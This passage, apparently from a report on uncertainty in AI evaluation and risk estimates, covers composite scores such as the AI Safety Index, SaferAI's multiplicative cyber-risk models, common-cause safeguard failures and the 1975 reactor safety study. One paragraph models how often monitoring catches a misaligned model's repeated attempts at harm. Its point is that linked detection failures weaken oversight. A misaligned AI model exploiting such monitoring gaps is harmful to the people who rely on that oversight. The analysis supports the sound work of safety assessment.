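This problem goes away when one suite is clearly the worst. The lowest score is then that suite's score, the other nine have no effect on it, and an ordinary interval works whatever the correlations are. Ordinary intervals become unreliable when two or more suites are close to the lowest score. If two suites are tied, a fall in either one lowers the minimum, but the minimum rises only if both rise. The usual methods for calculating intervals assume that small increases and decreases have equal and opposite effects, which isn't true at a tie.

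Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved a general version of this. When the component errors follow a bell curve in large samples, the standard bootstrap gives the right distribution for a composite only if the composite is fully differentiable at the true values, meaning that it has a single slope there. One of their examples is the larger of two means, which has no single slope when the means are equal, so the standard bootstrap fails at an exact tie however large the sample. They propose instead bootstrapping the component errors and separately estimating how the composite responds to changes in each direction.

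Sokolov and colleagues saw the instability in the credit data. They increased the disturbance to the inputs until the robustness score fell to the level of the accuracy score. At that point, the bootstrap interval for the lower of the two scores was narrower than the standard formula's interval, by 27% for the logistic regression and 23% for the random forest. Neither method is reliable at a tie, so the disagreement doesn't show which interval was better. Sokolov and colleagues advise looking at the separate intervals for each component or using a method designed for ties.

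A developer with enough items can also use one half to find the lowest-scoring suite and the other half to measure its score. The second half had no part in the selection, so bad luck in the first half does not bias the new score. However, the selected suite may not have the lowest true score, so the new score is on average a little too high as an estimate of the true minimum, which is the less cautious direction.

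### Weights and scales

Every interval so far is for a single, fixed method of combining the components, but the choice of method can matter more than sampling error. In the credit study, the logistic regression scored 0.535 when the team combined the metrics with a geometric mean, 0.631 with an ordinary average and 0.699 with a root-mean-square average, which emphasizes high values. These scores span 0.164, while the widest of the three 95% intervals spans 0.075.

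Statisticians who build composite indicators of countries' performance have dealt with this problem for decades. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposed making both kinds of analysis a routine part of building an index. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists the choices to examine, including which indicators to use, how to fill in missing data, how to put indicators on a common scale, which weights to use and how to combine the results.

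An uncertainty analysis is a Monte Carlo simulation in which these choices are the random inputs. It gives each country a range of possible ranks instead of a single rank. A sensitivity analysis works out which choice causes most of the spread. For any one choice, the basic measure is:

share due to the choice = (variance of the average result as that choice changes)/(total variance of the result)

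The average is over all the other choices. If the weights account for 60% of the variance in a country's rank and the treatment of missing data for 5%, there is little point in arguing about how to treat the missing data.

Each component's scale needs checking because it can change the component's effective weight without anyone noticing. If one component runs from 0 to 100 in practice and another from 40 to 60, the first has about five times as much influence on the ranking even when the stated weights are equal. A component has no influence on the ranking if all the scores on it are the same. Two components that rise and fall together act like one component with double the weight.

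Several AI benchmarks have published simpler checks of this kind. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use tools in long financial tasks, takes an unweighted average of nine metrics. Since AI graders produce six of them, those graders control 67% of a supposedly unweighted score. Dropping any one metric hardly changed the order of the 13 models. At worst, one pair out of 78 swapped places. (By itself, dropping one metric at a time could not expose an error common to all the AI-graded metrics, because at least five of the six would remain.)

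When the weights change, the top of a ranking tends to be more stable than the middle. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test on investment banking work, GPT-5.4 came first under every weighting tried and no model moved more than one place. *NFTBench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks involving digital tokens, had the same top three under three weightings, but Claude Haiku 5.5 fell from fourth to sixth under one of them. *ABAQUS* (2026), an index of the resources available for 4,559 languages, multiplied each of its six weights 1,000 times by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Of the languages with scores between 0 and 10, 96.7% stayed below 10. After a switch to equal weights, only 82.1% did, and the original order mostly disappeared in one higher band of scores.

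### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the best-known composite score of AI companies' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, 0 for an F), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

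| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
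| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall scores have two decimal places and no error bars. Readers can't calculate any, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't publish how far the reviewers differed. On governance, for example, some reviewers found too little evidence to assess DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Each reviewer also decided how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, so part of any disagreement may come from different weights rather than different judgments of the companies.

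Suppose five reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for a company typically differ from the average by 0.5, which is between one and two steps on the scale. The standard error of a domain score is then 0.5/√5, or 0.22. If the errors in the six domains are independent, the overall score has a standard error of 0.09, and the difference between two companies has a standard error of 0.13. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be too small to distinguish them, while the gap of 0.38 between Anthropic and OpenAI would be about three standard errors. A reviewer who is strict about everything would make the domain errors correlated, but much of that error cancels out when the same reviewer grades both companies.

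Trends between editions are less reliable than differences within one, because the panel changes. In the Future of Life Institute's December *AI Safety Index* (2025), the companies in fourth to eighth place scored between 1.17 and 0.98. By the summer, two of that edition's eight reviewers had left and one new reviewer had joined. If a new reviewer is one of five reviewers in every domain and grades one point lower than the person they replaced, every company's score falls by 0.2, about the same as the December gap between fourth and eighth place.

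The summer edition highlights Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. A stricter or more lenient panel can't easily explain both, because Meta's score rose by 0.22 while xAI's fell by 0.52. The institute also added two indicators on current harms, covering safety incidents and military use. These can't account for much of xAI's fall, since xAI already had an F in that domain. Its grades for safety frameworks, governance and information sharing all dropped. OpenAI's lower grade is much weaker evidence of change: its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, and the boundary for a C+ is 2.3. (The results table gives it a C and the text a C+.)

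No set of positive weights could move another company into the top three, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than all six other companies in every domain. Anthropic's first place is nearly as secure. The institute says that OpenAI leads on risk assessment, where both companies have a C+, and that Anthropic leads in every other domain. If the other five domains kept equal weights, risk assessment would need at least 57% of the total weight, up from 17% now, to put OpenAI first.

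Lower in the ranking, the order depends more on the weights, especially the weight of current harms. Meta has a D- in that domain, while Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have a C-. Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if the weight of current harms passed a threshold between 38% and 49% of the total. The threshold is uncertain because the published grades are rounded. Leaving the domain out would move xAI, which has an F there, from seventh to fifth, based on the letter grades.

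The ranking for fifth place can't be reproduced from the published letter grades because they are rounded. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, so any positive weighting of the letters would put it ahead. Yet Z.ai has the higher overall score. It must have scored slightly higher in some of the domains where the letters match, but readers can't see by how much.

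Reweighting can't reveal an error that affects all six domains. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Only five of the nine companies returned its survey. A company that is careful but secretive could get low grades in every domain, and changing the weights would leave it near the bottom. This is the same problem as a single grader marking all ten suites, so the standard error of 0.09 in the hypothetical example understates the uncertainty about the companies' real practices.

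### Whether to publish a single number

Supporters of composite indicators argue that people will use them. The OECD handbook lists their advantages: one figure is easier to understand than a long list of indicators, it can track progress, and it helps the public hold those in charge to account. It also attracts media attention, and through that the attention of policymakers. These are good reasons for an index of AI companies, since many people can understand that the best company got a C+, but few will read the evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies.

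Opponents object that the weights are arbitrary and would publish only the separate indicators. The handbook also warns that an index can hide serious failings in one area, and that people may choose indicators and weights to support a policy they already favor. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted benchmark questions by subject, skill and cultural context. Model rankings changed substantially from one category to another, and models with similar overall accuracy had different strengths. Anthropic's C+ likewise combines a B+ for information sharing with a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Someone who cares mostly about existential safety learns little from the average.

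The objection that the weights are arbitrary is weaker when the conclusion doesn't depend on them. The index can support the claim that the three leading companies are ahead, because they would stay ahead under any positive weights, but not the claim that Z.ai is safer than Alibaba Cloud. Publishing the companies in groups, with the domain scores and the spread of the reviewers' grades, would remove the false precision of a single index and keep most of its publicity value. The institute already publishes the domain grades, and it could publish the spread without identifying any reviewer.

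Averages are harder to defend when deciding whether to release a model. A model that scores 0.95 on nine suites and 0.20 on a tenth, which tests whether it refuses to help with biological weapons, has an average of 0.875. That average ranks it above a model that scores 0.80 on all ten, although the first model's failure on the tenth suite could be reason enough not to release it.

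## Errors in risk estimates built by multiplication

Averaging makes sense for scores on a common scale, such as pass rates on ten test suites. Estimates of real-world harm combine quantities in different units, and analysts usually multiply them. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, for example, estimate the yearly damage from one type of attack with four factors:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

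Each factor is a rate per unit of the one before it, so the units cancel and leave dollars per year. For example, if 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the expected damage is $50 million a year. Multiplication also fits because there is no damage if any factor is zero. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of succeeding at each step of an attack.

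The drawback of multiplying factors is that an error in any one of them changes the estimate by the same proportion. If the estimate assumes 100 groups and there are really 200, it is half of what it should be, even if the other three factors are correct.

### How relative errors add up

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the variance formula for sums also applies to products if errors are measured as ratios. Suppose a model multiplies ten positive factors. For each, the analyst gives a median, with the true value equally likely to be above or below it, and a 90% interval from one third of the median to three times the median. On a logarithmic scale, each interval extends ln 3, or about 1.10, to either side of the median.

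If the ten errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, the interval for the product extends √10 × 1.10, or 3.47, to either side. This converts back to a factor of e^3.47, or about 32, either way. If the errors move fully together, all ten factors can be three times too high or three times too low at once, and the interval extends by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, either way.

Suppose a risk estimate with a median of $50 million is the product of ten factors, each with a 90% interval from one-third of its median to three times its median. If the errors are independent, the estimate's 90% interval runs from about $1.5 million to $1.6 billion. If they are fully correlated, it runs from about $850 to $3 trillion, which is too wide to guide a decision. Averaging ten independent estimates divides the typical error by √10, but multiplying them increases the typical error on the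 logarithmic scale by a factor of √10.

Real errors probably lie between the two extremes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, which is rarely justified. A correlation of only 0.1 between every pair of factors would widen the interval in the example from a factor of 32 to a factor of 120.

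### Mean, median and best guess

The mean of a product can be far above its median. Suppose each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Then:

mean / median = e^(variance of the logarithm / 2)

A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side, so each factor's logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.10/1.645, or 0.67, and a variance of 0.446. For ten independent factors, these variances add up to 4.46. The ratio of the mean to the median is e raised to half that total, e^2.23, or about 9.3. The median damage is $50 million, so the mean is about $465 million.

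| Correlation between each pair of errors | 90% interval: factor either way | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 69 |
| 0.3 | 800 | 3,800 |
| 1 | 59,049 | 5 billion |

The last figure is absurd as an estimate of risk, since 5 billion times $50 million is far more than the world economy. It arises because a lognormal curve has no upper limit and its mean depends heavily on extreme values. Even with independent errors, the highest 5% of values account for about two thirds of the mean. Without them, the mean would be about three times the median instead of nine. An analyst who calculates a mean therefore relies on the part of the distribution that experts know least about.

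The mean is still the right figure for comparing expected damage with the cost of a safeguard, because it counts rare, very large losses. The median is the figure that the true value is equally likely to fall above or below. In the example with independent errors, the analyst should assign about an 85% probability to the true value being below the mean. The mean in that example is about nine times the median, so readers can misjudge the damage by that factor if a report gives a single "estimated damage" figure without specifying which one it is.

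Multiplying experts' best guesses gives a third, much lower figure. Experts asked for a central estimate tend to report the mode, the single most likely value, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The mode of each lognormal factor here is 64% of its median. The product of the ten modes is about $580,000, or 1/800 of the mean.

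### Probabilities near 1

The lognormal approximation fails for probabilities that aren't small. An estimate of 0.9 can be too high by any factor, but the true value can be at most a ninth higher than the estimate because probabilities can't exceed 1. If all ten factors were probabilities with a median of 0.5, their product would be about 1 in 1,000. The fully linked upper limit would be 59,049 times as high, or about 58, which is impossible for a probability.

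Probabilities near 1 also add much less uncertainty than estimates that could be off by a factor of three. Suppose that each of ten steps has a chance of success between 0.8 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. If the errors are independent, the product has a median of about 0.34, close to its mean of 0.35, and a 90% interval from about 0.24 to 0.48. Each end of the interval differs from the median by a factor of only about 1.4. In a model that combines such probabilities with open-ended quantities like the number of attackers, the open-ended quantities probably contribute most of the uncertainty.

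An estimate of a small probability, such as 1 in 10,000, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. This matters for safeguards because a risk model usually multiplies by a safeguard's chance of failing. If a safeguard works 95% of the time rather than 99%, its chance of failing is 5% rather than 1%, which makes the product five times larger. The same difference would have little effect on a product that used the safeguard's chance of working.

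### SaferAI's method

SaferAI's method, published in December 2025, replaces single values with ranges and carries them through the multiplication. Murray and colleagues first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations in cybersecurity. They narrow these by asking which have happened before, which are plausible and where AI is likely to help.

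They then divide each scenario into the four factors, and the chance of success into steps. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark, but splitting a step can introduce errors. An expert who judges a whole step can allow for attack routes that nobody has listed, which a model of its parts leaves out. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate the parts, so the combined figure may not describe any coherent attack.

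The team next estimates a baseline, the risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. It uses historical rates and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each model. To test the review, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one model and rewrote the reasons to match. The expert objected to all three. For one, the team had changed the most likely value from 50% to 85%, and the expert suggested 60%. This is encouraging but weak evidence that review catches errors, because the test used only one expert, who knew that some values might be false.

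To link the baseline to AI, the team uses benchmark results as indicators. The cyber models use Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team picks five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, experts consider an AI system that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimate the value of each factor if attackers had that system.

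An earlier SaferAI pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), tried this on a single step. Seven experts answered every question, starting from a baseline success rate of 25%. They put the rate at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve even the hardest selected tasks. The experts disagreed widely, and the team excluded two sets of answers after finding that those experts had misread the question. The disagreement has a limited effect on total risk, because raising this step's probability from 25% to 100% would only multiply the product by four.

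The full method collects ranges through the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). For each value, experts give the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the range contains the truth. Stating a confidence level is meant to make experts less overconfident. They then discuss the results as a group and submit revised figures, but they don't have to agree. One scenario with ten factors and five benchmark tasks requires 50 estimates from each expert in each round. To save effort, the team doesn't ask how AI would change a probability whose baseline is already 85% or more, since it has little room to rise.

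The team fits a curve to each expert's answers. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1 and so avoids the impossible values that a lognormal curve would allow. For quantities it uses a PERT distribution, which has a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

For example, if an expert says the number of attackers is most likely 20 but could be anywhere from 10 to 200, the fitted curve has a mean of 48. Unlike the best guess alone, the curve reflects how lopsided the expert's range is.

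Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation multiplies values drawn from these curves to give a distribution for the product. Estimating the mean accurately takes many draws when that distribution has a long upper tail. In the ten-factor example with independent errors, the mean of 1,000 draws would have a standard error of about 29%, and reducing it to 3% would take about 100,000 draws.

In each draw, the simulation picks one expert at random and takes every factor from that expert's curves. This keeps each expert's errors linked, because someone who overestimates how much AI helps attackers may do so for every factor. Suppose one expert thinks AI leaves all four factors unchanged, and another thinks it triples each of them. Drawing one expert at a time gives equal chances of no increase and an 81-fold increase, so the mean is 41-fold. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor,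 the mean would be 16-fold, and an 81-fold increase would occur in one draw in 16.

This sampling does not account for errors that all the experts share, or for correlated errors within one expert's ranges. For example, the true values of several factors could all fall near the top of their ranges.

### Results from nine cyber models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine types of attack. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine joined a panel that covered only one type, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight types, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked these answers for implausible values.

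The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. The authors suggest that this may be simply because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If so, the finding is little evidence of which factors experts understand better, but the quantities still contribute more of the uncertainty in the product.

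An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has a reason to give a wide range, and some experts did this more consistently than others. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the estimate's distance from the average. These correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8. The lower values suggest that some experts were too confident in their unusual estimates, although the group's average could be wrong too.

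For total risk, the human panel's mean was above the 75th percentile of the distribution. In a lognormal distribution, this happens only when the 90% interval extends more than about a factor of nine above and below the median. With nine experts, a single outlier can also produce such a result. If eight experts thought AI would double the risk and one thought it would multiply it by 100, the mean increase would be about 13-fold.

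In almost all of the nine models, the spread in total risk grew with AI capability. Part of this growth is automatic, because doubling every possible value of the damage also doubles the spread in dollars. For the ransomware scenario, the team removed this effect by dividing each distribution by the width of its middle half. The upper tail of the human panel's estimates still became heavier as capability rose, so the experts were less certain about more capable AI. The simulated experts' estimates showed no clear pattern.

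The team fixed one factor at a time and measured how much the distribution of total risk changed. All four factors contributed to the uncertainty to a similar degree, so better data on one alone would not make the total precise.

The increase in risk didn't have one main source either. The team used logarithms to divide it among the factors. For example, if AI doubles one factor and raises another by half, the risk triples, and the doubled factor accounts for ln 2/ln 3, or 63%, of the increase. The factor with the largest share varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

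### Simulated experts

Using simulated experts takes much less work than using a human panel, which can need a month of part-time work to complete one scenario. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied. If all three quantities were 70% too low, the product would be about 37 times too low. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

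The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, and their uncertainty about total risk was lower. The authors say this could reflect real agreement or personas that were too similar. The second explanation seems more likely, because one language model produced all five sets of answers, and any mistake the model made about cybercrime would probably appear in all of them.

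Narrow ranges can change the direction of a result. With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven scenarios but fell in two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Some simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the team also noticed that the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetric one. Suppose the baseline for a quantity runs from 1 to 30 with a most likely value of 2, so the PERT mean is 6.5. A new range from 1 to 5 with a most likely value of 2.5 has a mean of 2.7. The most likely value has risen by a quarter, but the mean has fallen by 59%, and multiplying several such factors would make the fall larger.

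Other evidence on simulated experts is mixed. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate simulated panels, cites a study in which their ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. In SaferAI's own tests, estimates based on two similar benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could still all be too low.

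### Limits of the estimates

The SaferAI team acknowledges that its intervals leave out the chance that an attack succeeds by a route nobody has modeled. Models of this kind can include that chance as a "leak" term, but the team set it to zero for simplicity, which makes the estimated chance of success too low if such routes exist.

The models also omit the correlation between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose it is equally likely that 50 attackers have a 5% success rate or that 200 attackers have a 20% success rate, and that each attacker makes one attempt a year. The expected number of successes is about 21 a year, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only about 16.

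The upper tails are probably too thin as well. Experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, not for the damage from the worst attacks, and people find it hard to judge how far rare catastrophes raise an average. The PERT curve also has a fixed maximum, whereas real losses may have no clear limit. The authors recommend modeling the tails separately and add that decision-makers may find the chance of exceeding a certain level of damage more useful than an expected value.

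The most serious error shared across factors may come from the benchmark scores. If testing fails to bring out a model's full capability (an elicitation gap), every factor that depends on those scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues treat the scores as accurate in their current models, but they expect that accounting for a possible elicitation gap would affect the results more than any other parameter.

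Some simplifications raise the risk estimates instead. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, and they don't allow for defenders improving their methods in response. Without estimates of all these effects, nobody can say whether the totals are too high or too low.

The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they published them, arguing that specific figures let experts find exactly where they disagree, which verbal ratings do not. The comparison between human and simulated experts supports this. If both panels had only rated the risk "high", they could have missed the tenfold difference between their estimates. The published factors show that this difference comes from the quantities. The argument justifies publishing the estimate for each factor, but it doesn't make the total reliable enough to decide whether to release a model.

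The method may also work less well outside cybersecurity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a similar calculation for biological risk. Uncertainty at each stage would carry through to the product, and a percentile of the result, rather than a single estimate, would trigger action. But biosecurity lacks cybersecurity's decades of incident records, so the experts would have to reason mostly about attacks that have never happened.

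### Berkeley's Bayesian networks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity want risk models to represent dependencies directly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, their January 2026 paper, proposes using Bayesian networks to estimate whether AI has pushed a cyber risk past an intolerable level. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain variable and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another.

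Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be weak or strong, and an attack has three steps. Each step succeeds 20% of the time with a weak system and 60% of the time with a strong one. The average for each step is 40%, and multiplying the three averages gives 6.4%. But the same system helps with all three steps, so the real chance is the average of 0.2³ and 0.6³, or 11.2%. A network with an arrow from the system's strength to each step gives the correct 11.2%. If a later test shows that the system is strong, the network raises the chance of success to 60% for each step and 21.6% for the whole attack.

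Jackson and colleagues also want to include defenses, so that the model can estimate which defensive measure would reduce the risk most. The model would output a probability for each risk level, from "low" to "intolerable", instead of a dollar figure for one scenario. They illustrate the idea with AI-assisted phishing but don't use the network to estimate an actual risk, so there are no results to compare with SaferAI's.

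SaferAI used expert estimates to define the input distributions for its Monte Carlo simulations. This is a counterexample to one argument for Bayesian networks, which is that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data to define those distributions. The two approaches also overlap, since SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks in which several factors depend on the same benchmark score. They differ mainly in how many dependencies they include and in whether they describe one attack or the wider balance between attackers and defenders.

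Adding dependencies requires more estimates. A four-level variable that depends on five other four-level variables needs 4⁵, or 1,024, separate probability distributions. The Berkeley team acknowledges that data on AI-enabled attacks may be too scarce to fill in a complex network, that experts often disagree, and that someone would have to keep revising the structure as threats change. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attacks prompting better defenses that then discourage attacks. When analysts can't estimate a dependency, they can calculate bounds on the result instead.

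### Order-of-magnitude bands

Another response to poor data is to give less precise answers. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in broad bands, with each likelihood level ten times the one below it. They deliberately prioritize covering many kinds of risk over being precise about a few, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

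Bands are a good way to report a final estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, because they don't imply precision the analyst lacks. But errors still compound when the analyst multiplies several banded factors. A band that covers a factor of ten extends about 3.2 times above and below its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, close to the factor of three in the earlier example. If an assessor puts ten independent factors in the correct bands, and each true value is equally likely to be anywhere in its band on that scale, the 90% interval for the product again extends a factor of about 32 either way, a total range of three bands. With only three factors, as in the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues use for the likelihood of a harmful scenario, the interval extends a factor of about seven either way.

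Bands can also hide real changes. If AI raised the success rate of one step from 25% to 35%, as the higher estimates for 2025 models in SaferAI's pilot suggested, the step could easily stay in the same band. Five such increases in one chain would make the attack more than five times as likely to succeed, and every step might still stay in its original band.

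## Combining safeguards, scenarios and claims whose failures may be linked

Multiplying the probabilities of several events gives the chance that they all happen only if each probability takes the earlier events into account. Developers often know just the separate probabilities. They may have tested each safeguard alone, for example, without measuring how often several fail at once. The separate probabilities still set limits on the joint one, however the events are linked. These limits are the Fréchet bounds. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

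max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ the smallest p

the largest p ≤ P(at least one happens) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

If one event has a probability of 90% and another 80%, the probability that both happen is between 70% and 80%. It can't exceed 80% because that is how often the second event happens. The first fails to happen 10% of the time and the second 20%, so at least one fails to happen at most 30% of the time, and both happen at least 70% of the time. The 30% is an example of the union bound, an upper limit on the probability that at least one of several events happens, found by adding their probabilities. The true probability reaches this limit when no two of the events ever coincide.

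The table applies the bounds to three problems in AI safety.

| Joint event | Separate probabilities | If independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three safeguards fail | 10% each | 0.1% | 0% to 10% |
| At least one of twenty releases causes a catastrophe | 1% each | 18% | 1% to 20% |
| All twenty subclaims of a safety case hold | 95% each | 36% | 0% to 95% |

When events tend to happen together, it is more likely that all of them happen, and less likely that at least one does, than if they were independent with the same individual probabilities. Linked failures therefore make a set of safeguards more likely to fail completely than the product of their failure probabilities suggests. But they make it less likely that at least one release in a series causes a catastrophe, and more likely that every subclaim in a safety case is true.

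### Safeguards with a shared cause of failure

Suppose harm requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If every failure comes from a common cause that disables all three, they fail together 10% of the time, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model for cases in between. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables all the components, while the rest are independent. If q is the failure rate of each safeguard, then approximately:

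P(all three fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)³

With q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the probability of joint failure is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. Linking a tenth of the failures makes joint failure about 11 times as likely as it would be if they were independent, and the common cause accounts for 93% of the total. The correlation between any two safeguards' failures is only about 0.09 here. By comparison, a correlation of 0.1 widened the interval for the average of ten test scores by only 38%.

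In this model, adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce the joint failure rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%. If failures were independent, it would cut the rate to a tenth of its value. Keeping three safeguards and halving β would reduce the rate to about 0.6%. A developer with several safeguards should therefore usually spend more on making them different from each other than on adding another.

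The developer has to test the safeguards together to estimate β, because tests of each one alone provide no information about it. By the rule of three, it takes 300 independent trials without a joint failure to show that the joint failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The beta-factor model is also crude. A real common cause might disable two safeguards and leave the third working, so for a given β the model somewhat overestimates the chance that all three fail.

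Shared causes of failure also weaken arguments that a safeguard will work at least once. One example is the monitoring step in Anthropic's August argument. Suppose monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each of a misaligned model's 20 attempts at harm. The chance of catching at least one is 98.8% if the detections are independent, but could be as low as 20% if they are linked. If there is a 10% chance that monitoring can't recognize this kind of behavior at all, the chance of catching any attempt is at most 90%, however many the model makes.

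### The 1975 reactor safety study

Nuclear engineers have faced the same problem. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400, or the Rasmussen report) estimated the chance of a core melt, which had never happened in a commercial reactor. The study traced sequences of failures that could lead to a melt, estimated each component's failure rate and combined the rates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked a panel under H. W. Lewis to review the study.

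Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that its error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They gave three reasons: too little data in many cases, an inability to quantify common-cause failures, and questionable statistical methods.

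One of their examples is the chance that three neighboring control rods, which shut the reactor down, all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion demands (10⁻¹²). The study team also considered a model in which 1% of single failures involve all three rods, which has the form of a beta-factor model with β = 0.01. Under that model, all three fail once in a million demands (10⁻⁶). The team treated the two results as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, 10⁻⁹.

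Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The independent model was so optimistic that it was useless as a lower bound, and nothing justified placing the true value midway between the two models' estimates on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average of the two estimates would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the study's figure. An analyst who gave the linked model only a 1% chance of being right would still get about 10⁻⁸, ten times the study's figure. The estimate depends almost entirely on how likely the analyst thinks a common cause is.

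The panel used operating experience as a rough check on the study's estimate for the whole shutdown system. Regulatory staff counted one failure in 659 reactor-years of operation, which a test had discovered at a reactor in Germany. Assuming that such a fault would last two weeks before a monthly test found it, the panel estimated that the system would fail on about 6 in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate. This is weak evidence that the study was wrong, because even if its estimate had been right, there would have been roughly a one in five chance of at least one such failure in that much operation.

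The nuclear industry's reviewers disagreed with the panel about the size of the risk but agreed that the error bars were too narrow. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, from the contractor Science Applications, compares the panel's findings with those of the Electric Power Research Institute. It concludes that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too narrow by a factor of 13. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report that he thought Norman Rasmussen, who led the study, agreed that it understated the uncertainty. According to the campaign group WISE International, the commission eventually stated that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's figure for overall risk.

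The panel called the analysis of accident sequences sound and wanted the commission to use it more, especially to decide which risks deserved attention. Where data were scarce, it preferred bounds to a single number and wanted the uncertainty carried through each later stage of the calculation. That advice suits AI safeguards, since developers know even less about common causes of failure than the reactor engineers did.

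### Risk over many releases

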